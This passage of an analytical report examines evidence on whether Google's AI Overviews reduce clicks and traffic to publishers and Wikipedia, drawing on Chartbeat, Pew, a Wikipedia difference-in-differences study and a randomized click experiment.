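Reid did not name any sites that had gained or lost traffic, or say how much had moved. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* also criticized Google for leaving out who was winning and losing. Even a full list would be hard to interpret, because Google chooses which links people see. If forums get more clicks after Google ranks them higher, the increase reflects Google's ranking as well as people's preferences.

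Reid discussed the subject again on the *FOMO Sapiens* podcast in November 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, quotes her as saying that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". She said AI can replace a web page made only to tell people the time zone in Japan, but not fashion writing. Someone who never cared about clothes might ask a chatbot what to wear, she said, but a person who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still wants to hear from other people. Reid saw continuing demand for personal expertise, unique experiences and in-depth research, and less interest in "very shallow surface level reporting".

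Her examples are convincing but limited. By giving them, she effectively admitted that AI answers take visits from some kinds of site, although she did not estimate how many.

A lot of journalism falls between a time-zone page and a fashion blog. A newspaper may spend months establishing a fact that fits in one sentence. The report is original and in-depth, as Reid recommends, but many readers want only the fact, and a summary can give it to them. In a May 2025 interview, Fox called it unlikely that a paragraph or two would replace "a full, well-researched article", because people enjoy reading. That is probably true of articles people read for pleasure, but less so of those they open to find out what happened.

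The available traffic estimates only partly fit Reid's account. Graphite, a marketing agency, used Similarweb data to compare search visits to large US sites in 2024 and 2025. Among sites ranked from about 10th to 1,000th, several of the largest declines were at sites that help with schoolwork, including Chegg (60%) and Study.com (54%), where an AI answer is an obvious substitute. But the ten sites with the largest percentage gains included the clothing shops Quince and Anthropologie, the shopping site Temu, Prime Video and ChatGPT's own website, and none was a forum, a podcast site or a personal blog. Big forums may still have gained more visits in absolute terms, since Graphite left the ten largest sites out of this ranking and found that traffic to them increased.

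### "The web is thriving"

Fox made his broadest and hardest-to-test claim on the *AI Inside* podcast on May 21, 2025, when he said, "From our point of view, the web is thriving." To support it, he cited Pichai's statement that there was 45% more content on the web, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving* (2025). He added that people had been predicting the death of the web for 25 years.

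An increase in content is a weak answer to a complaint about lost readers. If the web has 45% more pages but Google sends it the same number of clicks, the average page gets 31% fewer. The amount of content shows that people and companies still think publishing is worthwhile, but not whether they earn enough from it to pay reporters.

By contrast, Google's lawyers told a US court on September 5, 2025, that "today, the open web is already in rapid decline". Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Court Doc* (2025) quotes the sentence. The lawyers were arguing against a proposal to break up Google's advertising business, which they said would speed up the decline and harm publishers that depend on display ads.

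Google then explained that it had meant "open-web display advertising", not the open web as a whole (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google got caught saying the open web is in 'rapid decline'*). The explanation is plausible, since the case was about advertising and the same sentence in the filing goes on to mention display-ad revenue. Advertisers can also move their money to apps and video while people visit websites as often as before, so the filing is poor evidence that Google's clicks were falling. For a publisher that depends on display ads, though, a rapid decline in that market is hard to reconcile with a thriving web.

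### The best evidence for Google's view

The agency Graphite provides the strongest outside support for Reid's claim about the total. It analysed Similarweb's estimates for about 40,000 of the largest sites in the United States and found that visits from search engines fell by 2.5% from February to December 2024 to January to November 2025. Graphite attributed some widely repeated claims of a fall of 25% or more to surveys that rely on people's memories and to very small samples of sites.

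The agency's chief executive, Ethan Smith, disclosed that he has a financial interest in the result because the company sells services that help sites get search traffic. He also tested Similarweb's estimates against the actual records of eight sites and found a median correlation of 0.86. The estimates therefore usually rose and fell in the same months as real traffic, but they could still have misstated the size of the changes, since the correlation would be the same if every change were understated by half.

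Total clicks could fall only slightly even if AI Overviews greatly reduce clicks on the searches that show them. Graphite cites research by Ahrefs in which the top result's click-through rate was 35% lower when an AI Overview was present, and other Ahrefs research in which about 30% of searches had one. If clicks on all results fell by 35% on those searches, and those searches would otherwise get a typical number of clicks, total clicks would fall by about 10.5%. Growth in the number of searches could offset most of that fall.

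Older features had also already taken some of the clicks. Before AI Overviews, Google often answered questions with a featured snippet, a short extract from one web page at the top of the results. Graphite says snippets appeared on 80% of the searches that now show an AI Overview. But it also says snippets used to appear on 20% of all searches and AI Overviews now appear on 30%, so the proportion would be at most two-thirds. Either way, a site that loses clicks to an AI Overview may have lost many of them to a snippet years ago.

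Some declines also began before AI summaries existed, so the summaries can't explain all of the lost traffic. Reid complained that outside reports counted changes from before the AI features existed, but she did not name the reports. Abu-Fadel gives a possible example, the Journal's figures for Business Insider, The Washington Post and HuffPost, which measure declines since 2022, two years before AI Overviews launched. The sites that get press coverage may also be unusual. Graphite says a major news outlet covered a study of 19 sites with a headline about the one that had lost the most search traffic, although some of the others had gained it.

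A search without a click may not mean that a website lost a reader. Google said that some people rephrase a search before they click, and others want only a phone number or a sports score. Google was showing those on the results page long before it had AI summaries.

Graphite's data support both Google's claim about total clicks and news publishers' claim that they are losing visitors. Search visits to news sites fell by more than 10%, as did visits to health, cooking and entertainment sites, while clothing and shopping sites gained. Medium-sized sites, from about the 100th largest to the 10,000th, lost the most.

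The data also end in November 2025, and some later figures are worse. Brainlabs, a marketing agency, examined traffic to 54 of its clients, many of them large advertisers, from January 2025 to April 2026. Digiday reported that 46 lost traffic and that total visits fell by 10.5%. Unpaid search visits dropped from around 20 million a month to fewer than 15 million after September 2025, when AI Overviews began to appear on at least 30% of US results pages. One agency's clients do not represent the whole web, and the timing alone does not prove that AI Overviews caused the drop. But most of these companies were not publishers, so falling public interest in news would not explain their losses.

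## What publishers' own traffic records show

Many publishers have lost a large share of their visitors from Google. Chartbeat, whose software tracks readers on news and media sites, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN, reported a fall of about 37%. These records are good evidence of how many visits publishers have lost but weaker evidence of the cause, since changes in rankings or in readers' interests can produce the same drop.

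### Chartbeat's network

Google referrals to publishers fell 40%, twice the previous year's decline, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If the earlier decline was 20%, publishers lost 52% of their Google Search visits over the two years.

Publishers' total traffic fell much less than their traffic from Google Search. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that pageviews from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Average weekly pageviews from all sources fell 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal variation. News and media sites get most of their pageviews from sources other than Google Search. The largest source is links from other pages on the same site, which supplied about 38% of pageviews in 2024 and 41% by the end of 2025.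 Visits with no recorded source, which Chartbeat calls "dark social", include those from emails, apps and private messages. They rose from about 7% of pageviews to 10% by January 2026.

Search brings publishers more pageviews than Chartbeat attributes to it. If a reader arrives from Google and then opens two more articles, Chartbeat counts one pageview from search and two from internal links, but the site would lose all three if that reader never arrived.

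In North America, search engines supplied 21% of publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2025 and 12% a year later, according to Chartbeat figures in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). If total pageviews there held steady, as Chartbeat says they did across its network, pageviews from search fell by 43%. The largest quarterly drop, from 21% to 16%, came at the end of 2025. Search's share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%.

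In Chartbeat's earlier report, search traffic fell most at small sites, by 60% at those with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, compared with 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at those with more than 100,000. Chartbeat attributes the difference to large publishers' better-known names and more loyal readers. Its figures cover only publishers that use its software, so they may not represent the many small sites that don't.

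### Ziff Davis, DMG Media and Digital Content Next

Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, gave analysts the 37% figure on November 6, 2026. Unpaid Google referrals fell by that much in the third quarter, after falling about 23% a year earlier, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). For every 100 visits Google sent the company in the third quarter of 2024, it therefore sent about 49 in the same quarter of 2026. That decline is close to the two-year loss in Chartbeat's network.

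Ziff Davis did not disclose how many clicks it received. Shah compared its clicks with how often its links appeared in AI summaries, but that ratio does not measure lost visits. Executives have little reason to exaggerate bad news to their investors, but Ziff Davis is open to licensing its content, and a larger traffic loss may strengthen its case for payment.

The 37% fall in visits cost Ziff Davis a much smaller share of its revenue. In late 2025 Shah estimated that about 17.5% of its revenue depended on search, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. If that part fell by 37%, total revenue would fall by about 6.5%. Revenue actually fell by 5.6% in the third quarter of 2026, though the company had other problems, including lost market share at its medical news site, MedPage Today.

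DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, told the CMA that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, Abu-Fadel reports. DMG blamed AI Overviews. The 89% figure was the largest fall, not the average, and it may have affected few of the company's visits. If a site had received 5% of its Google visits from searches with an 89% fall, it would have lost about 4.5% of its Google visits.

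An older survey by the trade body Digital Content Next found smaller losses. Google traffic to 19 of its members fell by 1% to 25% in May and June 2025. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI Overviews have since spread to many more searches.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Some published figures count visits from Google, while others count visits from all sources. People Inc. reported a 26% fall in sessions on its core websites (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). Sessions are visits from any source, including social media and typing in the address.

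Other figures are outside estimates. *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) compares seven French and six British news sites using Similarweb data. The table gives the median loss in each country.

| Publishers | Fall | What fell | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds in Chartbeat's network | 40% | Visits from Google Search | July 2025 to July 2026 |
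| Ziff Davis | About 37% | Visits from unpaid Google results | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 |
| DMG Media | Up to 89% | Click-through rate | 2025 |
| 19 members of Digital Content Next | 1% to 25% | Visits from Google | May and June 2025 |
| People Inc. | 26% | Visits from all sources | Reported November 2026 |
| Seven French news sites | 26.4% | Estimated visits from search | September 2025 to September 2026 |
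| Six British news sites | 31.6% | Estimated visits from search | September 2025 to September 2026 |

Click-through rates don't measure visits either. If a site's rate drops by 40%, it still gets the same number of visits if its links appear 67% more often, but it loses more than 40% of its visits if they appear less often.

The effect a publisher reports can depend on which measure it uses. At the Swiss newspaper Le Temps, the click-through rate on news searches fell by 40% after AI Overviews arrived in Switzerland in March 2025, but the total audience stayed stable, according to De Marchi (2026), in *Bérengère Farcot (Le Temps)*.

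Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, cites a study of eight publishers for a prediction about the third quarter of 2027. Because this is a forecast, it does not show how many visits publishers have already lost.

### Le Monde

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode for searches in French on July 22, 2026. About seven weeks later, Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde Group, said the group's audience had not dropped suddenly, apart from the usual seasonal changes. The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026) reports that in November he was still arguing that publishers were too quick to blame AI.

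Dreyfus was describing Le Monde's total audience, and the company gave no separate figure for visits from Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*. Le Monde's apps supplied 36% of its traffic in August, and people who open an app bypass Google's results page. Dreyfus said search engines supply about half of the visits to major news websites. If that holds for Le Monde's website, a 30% fall in search visits would reduce total traffic across the website and apps by just under 10%. Growth in the apps or an ordinary summer change could hide a loss of that size.

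Le Monde also gained 24,000 subscribers in July and 24,000 in August, which Dreyfus called record months. He did not say where the new subscribers came from, and AI Overviews were available for only the last ten days of July. These gains show that Le Monde's business was growing, but a publisher can gain subscribers while losing casual readers from search.

Its English edition is a slightly better test, because many of its readers live in countries that already had AI Overviews. The English edition's traffic rose by 7% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That figure is for total traffic, and a growing publication can gain readers even if each search brings it fewer.

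Early reports from other French publishers were mixed. In August, APIG, a press alliance that includes Le Monde, asked France's competition authority to act, citing an official estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic by 33% to 38% in other European markets. But it too said its members' early reports showed no massive effect. By October, OUR(S)'s *Google AI Overviews met les sites d'information en difficulté* was describing a sharp fall in the traffic Google sent to French media.

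### Before and after the French launch

AI Overviews launched later in France than in Britain, so traffic in the two countries can be compared. If AI Overviews had caused most of the decline in French traffic, French sites should have started losing visitors after July 22, and their traffic should have fallen relative to that of British sites.

Smyrnaios found that the French decline began in April. Google made a broad change to its rankings between March 27 and April 8, after which 239 sites in France lost positions and 17 gained them. In the year to September, the median French site lost 22.1% of its total visits, compared with 26.6% in Britain. AI Overviews on French searches cannot have caused the French losses before late July, because there were none before then.

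The comparison is less informative about the period after the launch. The gap between the two countries' search traffic widened by several points to France's disadvantage in the summer, then reversed in September, and Smyrnaios considers 13 sites too few to tell which country did worse. AI Overviews could also have caused a good part of the British losses, even if a ranking change caused most of the French decline.

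Smyrnaios also examined 161 searches that brought visitors to three large French sites. In September, 19% of the clicks came from searches with an AI Overview, up from 0.3% in July. The proportion was 61.4% for searches for a particular brand or service and 2.9% for informational searches. None of the 12 searches that produced an AI Overview concerned current news. One was "programme tv", a search for television listings that brought Le Figaro 361,000 clicks in September, more than its ten biggest informational searches combined.

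AI Overviews therefore threatened service pages that help pay for journalism. They rarely appeared on the news searches in this sample, but visits from those searches were also falling. The percentages may understate the effect of AI Overviews because they count only the clicks that people still made, so a search that lost nearly all its clicks to an AI Overview would hardly change them.

A study by Ahrefs found a clearer sign that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. It compared Search Console records from 963 sites for the 28 days before the French launch and the nine days after. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Overviews*, reports that the median click-through rate fell by 5.7% and median clicks by 8.8%. Among sites where more than 20% of searches produced a summary, the median click-through rate fell by 23.1%.

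Sites with more AI Overviews lost more clicks per impression, as one would expect if the summaries were responsible. A general drop in demand would reduce impressions as well as clicks, and would not obviously lower the click-through rate more at these sites. But the data cover only nine days, during the French summer holidays, and sites with many AI Overviews publish different material from those with few.

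### Other possible causes

As with Reddit, Ziff Davis's records alone cannot separate the effect of a lower ranking from that of AI summaries. DMG's click-through rates can do so only if its links kept the same positions. Chartbeat's sample is more useful because it covers hundreds of publishers, so if Google moved one above another, their gains and losses would partly cancel. But its totals cannot rule out a change that favoured forums, videos or shops over publishers in general.

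USA Today Co. blamed a 32% fall in one kind of advertising revenue partly on a Google spam policy against interfering with a browser's back button, which took effect on June 15, 2026. It also blamed fewer search referrals and the loss of an advertising partner.

People may be asking chatbots such as ChatGPT questions instead of searching Google. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network, so their referrals have not made up for the visits lost from search. Publishers' records cannot show how many searches chatbots have replaced, because they don't include people who read a chatbot's answer without clicking. Google says searches are growing, which makes a general move to chatbots unlikely, but people may have moved particular kinds of question. Chatbots are a poor explanation for the 89% fall in DMG's click-through rate, because a search that never happens does not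 directly lower that rate.

More than a billion people voted in elections in 2024, and Chartbeat considers the quieter news of 2025 a likely reason for the small drop in total pageviews. The choice of starting month can also make a large difference to the measured fall in search traffic. Google Search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford, whose Reuters Institute published the Chartbeat data. Library Learning Space (2026) reports a fall of only 21% when measured from May 2023. Referrals must therefore have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of the US presidential election.

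A quiet news cycle is a less convincing explanation for the 40% fall to July 2026. Chartbeat had expected the men's football World Cup, which ended that month, to attract readers. Total traffic in the network also held steady, which would be surprising if people had lost interest in the news.

Facebook's referrals to publishers halved in a year, according to *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months* (Majid, 2024). That could help explain a long decline in total visits, but it does not directly reduce clicks from Google. It would raise search's share of the remaining traffic, so it cannot explain why that share fell in Chartbeat's data. It may have a smaller, indirect effect on clicks from Google if people who no longer see a newspaper on Facebook also stop searching for it.

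A paywall usually stops readers after they click, so adding one should have little immediate effect on referrals, though readers may later learn to avoid the site. Paywalls are unlikely to explain Ziff Davis's losses, since CNET, IGN and PCMag are largely free to read. Chartbeat's published totals do not separate sites that added a paywall from those that did not, so they cannot rule out the effect, and neither can DMG's figure.

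**Reading habits.** *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that direct visits and searches for publishers' names had been falling for some time and that AI is not the root cause. When someone types a newspaper's name into Google and clicks its site, the visit counts as a Google referral, so if readers became less loyal, the records would show a loss of search traffic. But *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits to publishers in Chartbeat's network grew, and this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in loyalty.

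People may also be using websites less. SparkToro found that visits to the top million sites had fallen by 12.2% since 2022, although the number of people online had grown by 24% (Rijo, 2026, *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*). Apps, AI answers and unusually heavy web use during the pandemic could all have contributed.

### How much AI Overviews could explain

Even if Google's total is stable, Chartbeat's and Ziff Davis's records leave little doubt that many publishers have lost about half their Google visits in two years.

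A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews did not cause all of the 40% loss Chartbeat measured in the latest year. Similarweb estimates that they appeared on 15% of results pages in mid-2025 and 43% a year later. If each one removed 35% of the clicks on an otherwise typical search, as Ahrefs found for the top result, about 95 of every 100 potential clicks would remain in the first year and 85 in the second, a fall of about 10%. Even if each one removed every click in both years, the number remaining would fall from 85 to 57, or by 33%.

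The calculation leaves out AI Mode, and the result depends heavily on what a site publishes. AI Overviews appear less often on news searches than on many others, and much more often on searches for product reviews. Among the review searches Semrush tracks, the share with an AI Overview rose from about 30% to 89% in a year. At a site that relied on those searches, an AI Overview would need to remove only about 53% of clicks to produce a 37% fall. AI Overviews could therefore account for most of the loss at a publisher such as Ziff Davis, which reviews electronics on CNET and PCMag, but much less of the loss at a newspaper with a similar decline.

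## What browsing records and Wikipedia visits show

A publisher's own records cannot show what its readers would have done without an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, compared searches that produced a summary with searches that did not, and reports that people clicked an ordinary result about half as often when there was a summary. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared websites whose readers had AI Overviews with similar sites whose readers did not, and estimated that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 5% in 2024. Neither study assigned the summaries at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of each result.

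### The Pew study of March 2025

Pew Research Center used the browsing panel of 900 US adults described earlier. An app recorded the address of every page they visited in March 2025, but not the page's contents, so Pew used a web-scraping service to repeat the panel's 68,879 different Google searches between April 7 and 17. AI summaries appeared in the results of 12,593 of them. Pew counted a click if the next address a person visited after searching matched a link on the first page of results or one of the first three sources in the summary.

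| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went elsewhere | About 65% | About 69% |

Clicks on sources inside the summaries made up for little of the difference. People clicked a link of either kind on 9% of pages with a summary, 40% below the rate for pages without one. A higher share of people ended their session after seeing a page with a summary, which suggests that many had found their answer. Pew counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds, however, so the figure includes people who had only switched to another app.

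Pew repeated the March searches in April, and the delay probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Google was adding AI Overviews to many more searches that spring, so some searches that had one in April would not have had one in March. Counting these in the group with summaries makes the two groups look more alike. Pew would also have missed a click if the link had dropped off the first page by April. That was most likely for news searches, which rarely had summaries, so it would mainly have lowered the click rate for pages without one.

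### Google's objection to the comparison

Google said in August 2025 that critical studies used flawed methods and isolated samples, according to eMarketer's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. The company has also argued that AI Overviews users type longer, more complex searches, as Küstür (2026) reported on the Turkish site Teknoblog.

Pew Research Center's own data support the argument about longer searches. Summaries appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of those with ten words or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. A year later, Xu and colleagues found that questions were nearly seven times as likely as other searches to produce a summary. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not want to visit a website, unlike someone who types "facebook", and would have been less likely to click even before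 Google had AI summaries.

This difference could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose people click after 16% of keyword searches and 6% of questions, whether or not they see a summary. If Google shows a summary on 80 out of 1,000 keyword searches and 120 out of 200 questions, the click rate would be 10% on pages with a summary and about 15% on pages without one. If people clicked after about 4% of questions, the rate on pages with a summary would fall to the 9% that Pew found.

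Pew's percentages do not adjust for the type of search, so they cannot show how much of the gap the summaries caused. But the summaries probably caused most of it. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that a later experiment that assigned summaries at random found a fall of about 40%.

The complaint about isolated samples is weaker. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 15%, because the data include more than 12,000 searches that showed a summary. That holds even though a panel of 900 people is tiny next to Google's audience. The result does cover only Americans who agreed to let an app track them, in a single month. Google has since redesigned the links in its summaries several times, so the 1% figure may be out of date.

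Google's older featured snippets also make the comparison harder to interpret. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that an AI Overview sometimes replaces a snippet, sometimes appears beside one, and sometimes appears where there was none before. Pew's study compares results pages that have an AI summary with those that don't, but some of the pages without one probably had a snippet that answered the question and already kept people from clicking.

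### Wikipedia in English, German and French

Researchers can also compare traffic across Wikipedia's language editions, because Wikipedia publishes its traffic data and covers the same subjects in many languages. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of US search in May 2024 but did not start launching them in the European Union until March 2025. Many readers of English Wikipedia therefore had AI Overviews well before most readers of the German and French editions.

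Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French ones. For each article, they counted visits directly from search engines each month from December 2023 to December 2024. They then compared the change in English visits after AI Overviews launched with the change in the other language, a method called difference-in-differences. If English visits fell from 100 to 90 while German visits fell from 100 to 95, they would attribute only the extra English decline, about 5%, to AI Overviews.

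Their model has the form:

expected visits = exp(a + m + β × English × After)

Here *a* is an article's usual popularity in a given language, and *m* is the effect of a particular month on both languages. "English" is 1 for English articles and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 from May 2024 onwards. β measures how much English visits changed relative to visits in the other language after the launch. The estimate for β was −0.0561 against German and −0.0494 against French, so English visits fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French.

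The researchers averaged the two and calculated that English Wikipedia received about 100 million fewer visits a month from search. Wikipedia carries no ads, but they estimated that the same drop would cost a site with ads $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, put the loss at about 15%, a figure Xu and colleagues still cite. It measured all page views instead of visits from search, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also compared numbers of views instead of percentages, which matters because English articles had nearly ten times as many views as the others. Between the two halves of the study, average daily views per article fell by 17% in English, from 1,458 to 1,216, and by about 14% in the other languages together, which was only 21 views. Subtracting 21 from the English loss of 242 leaves a fall of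 15% that seems to come from AI Overviews. Comparing the percentages leaves a fall of only about 4%.

### How far the Wikipedia estimate depends on its assumptions

The new estimate is correct only if, without AI Overviews, English visits would have risen and fallen in proportion to German and French visits. Nobody can observe that directly, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan checked whether English visits were already diverging from the others before the launch. They found no steady divergence in the five months before May 2024, and no significant fall when they treated March as the launch date.

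Individual months did differ, though, and the researchers tested how much drift would undermine the result. The estimated fall stayed statistically distinguishable from zero as long as no monthly shift after the launch exceeded 40% of the largest pre-launch shift for German, or 35% for French. They consider this robust because such shifts could add up over eight months. But a few shifts as large as the largest pre-launch one, all in the same direction, could still account for the whole fall.

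The estimated loss also depends heavily on the comparison language. Compared with Japanese articles from May to July 2024, English visits from search fell by 16.5%, about three times as much as in the main results. The researchers treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because Japanese Wikipedia has a different audience and the period is shorter. Summer may also affect the two audiences differently. German and French are probably better comparisons, but the Japanese result suggests that the true loss is less certain than the similarity of the two main estimates implies.

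Wikipedia's data also do not show which country a reader is in. English Wikipedia has readers worldwide, but until August 2024 only those in the United States had AI Overviews by default. Google added six countries that month, including India and the UK, and more than 100 countries and territories in late October. The 5% is therefore an average over all visits from search, including many from people who could not have seen a summary.

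As a rough calculation, if 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits came from the United States and 35% of the searches behind those visits showed a summary, then 14% of all its search visits were exposed to summaries. The summaries would have had to remove about 37% of those visits to cause the estimated overall loss of 5%. If only 10% of the US searches showed a summary, just 4% of visits were exposed, and losing all of them would still not add up to a 5% loss.

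In January 2025, Semrush found AI Overviews on only 6.5% of US desktop searches. They were probably much more common on the factual questions that Wikipedia answers, and later launches in other countries exposed more of its readers to them. Still, an estimate of 5% looks high for such an early period, and something else may have caused part of it.

### Google's objection to the referral measure

Southern (2026) reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* on September 11 that Google disputes the referral metric in the Wikipedia study. The metric is limited because it covers all search engines, not just Google. Google has about 90% of the market, but Microsoft's Bing introduced a similar feature in the summer of 2024, so Bing may account for some of the lost visits.

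Wikipedia also withholds the monthly count for an article when fewer than ten visits come from search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan filled these gaps with zeros, tens and combinations of the two, and the estimates hardly changed.

The measure's most important limit is that it counts only the first article a person opens from a search engine, which makes the loss look smaller. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from links between its own articles, and a reader who never arrives doesn't follow those links either. In the revised paper, the researchers claim only to have measured direct visits from search and say the total loss could be larger.

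A measurement error that affected every language equally would mostly cancel out when the languages are compared. A false fall of 5% would require a change, around May 2024, in how Wikipedia recorded search visits to its English pages but not to its German or French ones. Google's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that the 5% covers Wikipedia's whole loss than to doubt that Wikipedia lost visits at all.

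### The advertising on pages that summaries cite

A lost visit costs a publisher more if the page carries advertising. Xu and colleagues found ads on at least 50.6% of the pages cited in their sample of AI Overviews, which contained 61,212 citations. They identified ads by counting embedded frames that matched EasyList, a public set of rules for recognising ads. The figure is a minimum because they counted all pages on social and video platforms as free of ads without opening them. Excluding those platforms, the share is about 59%.

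The proportion was highest for searches about hobbies (63%) and sports (60%) and lowest for travel (27%) and health (28%). Publishers in fields with low figures may still have a lot to lose, since their sites may depend on subscriptions or sales instead of ads. The method also shows only whether a page has ads, not how much a visit earns.

USA Today, whose chief executive was threatening to leave Google in July, was the only news publisher among the five most cited sites in the audit. It ranked fifth, with 2.8% of all citations, behind YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. The sample included many sports searches, which may have favoured it. 56% of the cited sites received only one citation in 40 days.

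Summaries were also more common on some busy news days, when publishers would normally expect many visitors from search. They appeared on 22.3% of the searches on March 16, 2026, after the Oscars, and on 32.1% on April 2, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission, compared with 13.7% over the whole period. But subjects with more searches did not generally have more summaries, so the higher rates may have had more to do with these two events than with busy news days in general.

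Xu and colleagues argue that AI Overviews take advertising income from publishers while leaving Google's own intact. They did not measure lost traffic and rely on other studies, including the Wikipedia paper, for that evidence. Their evidence about Google's income is weak. Only 164 of the 7,583 results pages with a summary, or 2.2%, had a Google ad, and 39 of those had one above the summary. The researchers note that trending searches attract few ads and that commercial searches would probably show more. They recorded ads only on pages with a summary, so they cannot tell whether Google shows more or fewer ads when a summary appears.

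### Why Wikipedia's loss looks so much smaller than news sites' losses

Chartbeat's 40% fall in publishers' visits from Google includes losses from every cause, while the 5% fall for Wikipedia is only the part of the English edition's decline that the German and French editions did not share.

Wikipedia's overall losses are larger. Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found 8% fewer visits by people between March and August 2025 than a year earlier. The foundation blamed generative AI and social media. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* uses Similarweb's estimates to report a fall of 22.7% from March 2022 to March 2025. More than two of those three years came before the US launch of AI Overviews, so Wikipedia, like many publishers, was probably also losing visitors for other reasons.

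The Wikipedia study also covers an earlier period, ending in December 2024. Chartbeat's figure covers the year to July 2026, when AI Overviews appeared on far more searches.

The same effect per search can therefore lead to very different total losses. If each summary removes 37% of clicks, as in the calculation above, a site with summaries on 14% of its searches would lose about 5% of its search visits. A product-review site with summaries on 89% of its searches, the share that Semrush found for review terms in 2026, would lose about 33%.

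Newspapers' losses are harder to explain this way because summaries appear less often on news searches. If summaries appeared on 20% of a newspaper's searches, the same effect would reduce its search visits by about 7%. A summary also seems more likely to replace an encyclopedia entry than a news report, though Wikipedia may regain some visits because summaries cite it so often. The Wikipedia study is too early to show how AI Overviews affected newspapers in 2026. But a newspaper that lost 40% of its Google visits must either have had summaries on far more of its searches than the averages for news suggest, or have lost many of its readers for other reasons.

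## A controlled experiment on AI summaries and clicks

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University randomly assigned who saw AI Overviews, which avoided the main weakness of the Pew and Wikipedia studies. They found that a summary reduces clicks to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where it appears. Across all searches the loss was smaller, roughly 16%, because most searches had no summary. The visits that websites lost seemed no worse than the ones they kept, which contradicts one of Google's explanations for falling traffic.

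### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited US participants between January 7 and 27, 2026, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use a desktop computer, with Chrome as their only browser and Google as their main search engine. They also needed a recent history of ordinary browsing, including at least ten visits to Google in the previous 20 days. PPC Land reports that 1,065 of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey entered the experiment. The researchers excluded 19 people who worked for a Google programme that rates search results.

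Each participant installed a Chrome extension that placed them at random in one of three groups:

- 396 people used Google as normal and saw AI Overviews whenever Google showed them.
- 374 people used Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people got AI Mode for every search.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) report in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, the April draft of their paper, that the extension recorded the pages people visited, what they clicked and how far they scrolled. It also recorded when Google had tried to show a summary, even if the participant never saw it. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups on searches that triggered a summary, whereas Pew had to compare searches that triggered a summary with searches that didn't.

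Few participants realised what the study was testing. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. According to Radsch, Sen said only one person thought the study was about AI Overviews.

The main experiment lasted two weeks for each person and ended on February 10. The researchers then swapped the first two groups, keeping the roughly 60% of participants who still had the extension installed. Clicks fell among people who now saw summaries and rose among people who no longer did, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. The reversal makes it unlikely that the groups differed only because one contained people more inclined to click.

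### Clicks with and without a summary

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. The new version covers 68,089 searches by the first two groups, and about 41% of them triggered a summary. The table gives the results for those searches only.

| Measure | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |
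| Clicks in the same tab that led back to the results page | About 40% | About 40% |
| Visits that ended within ten seconds with no interaction | About 18% | About 18% |

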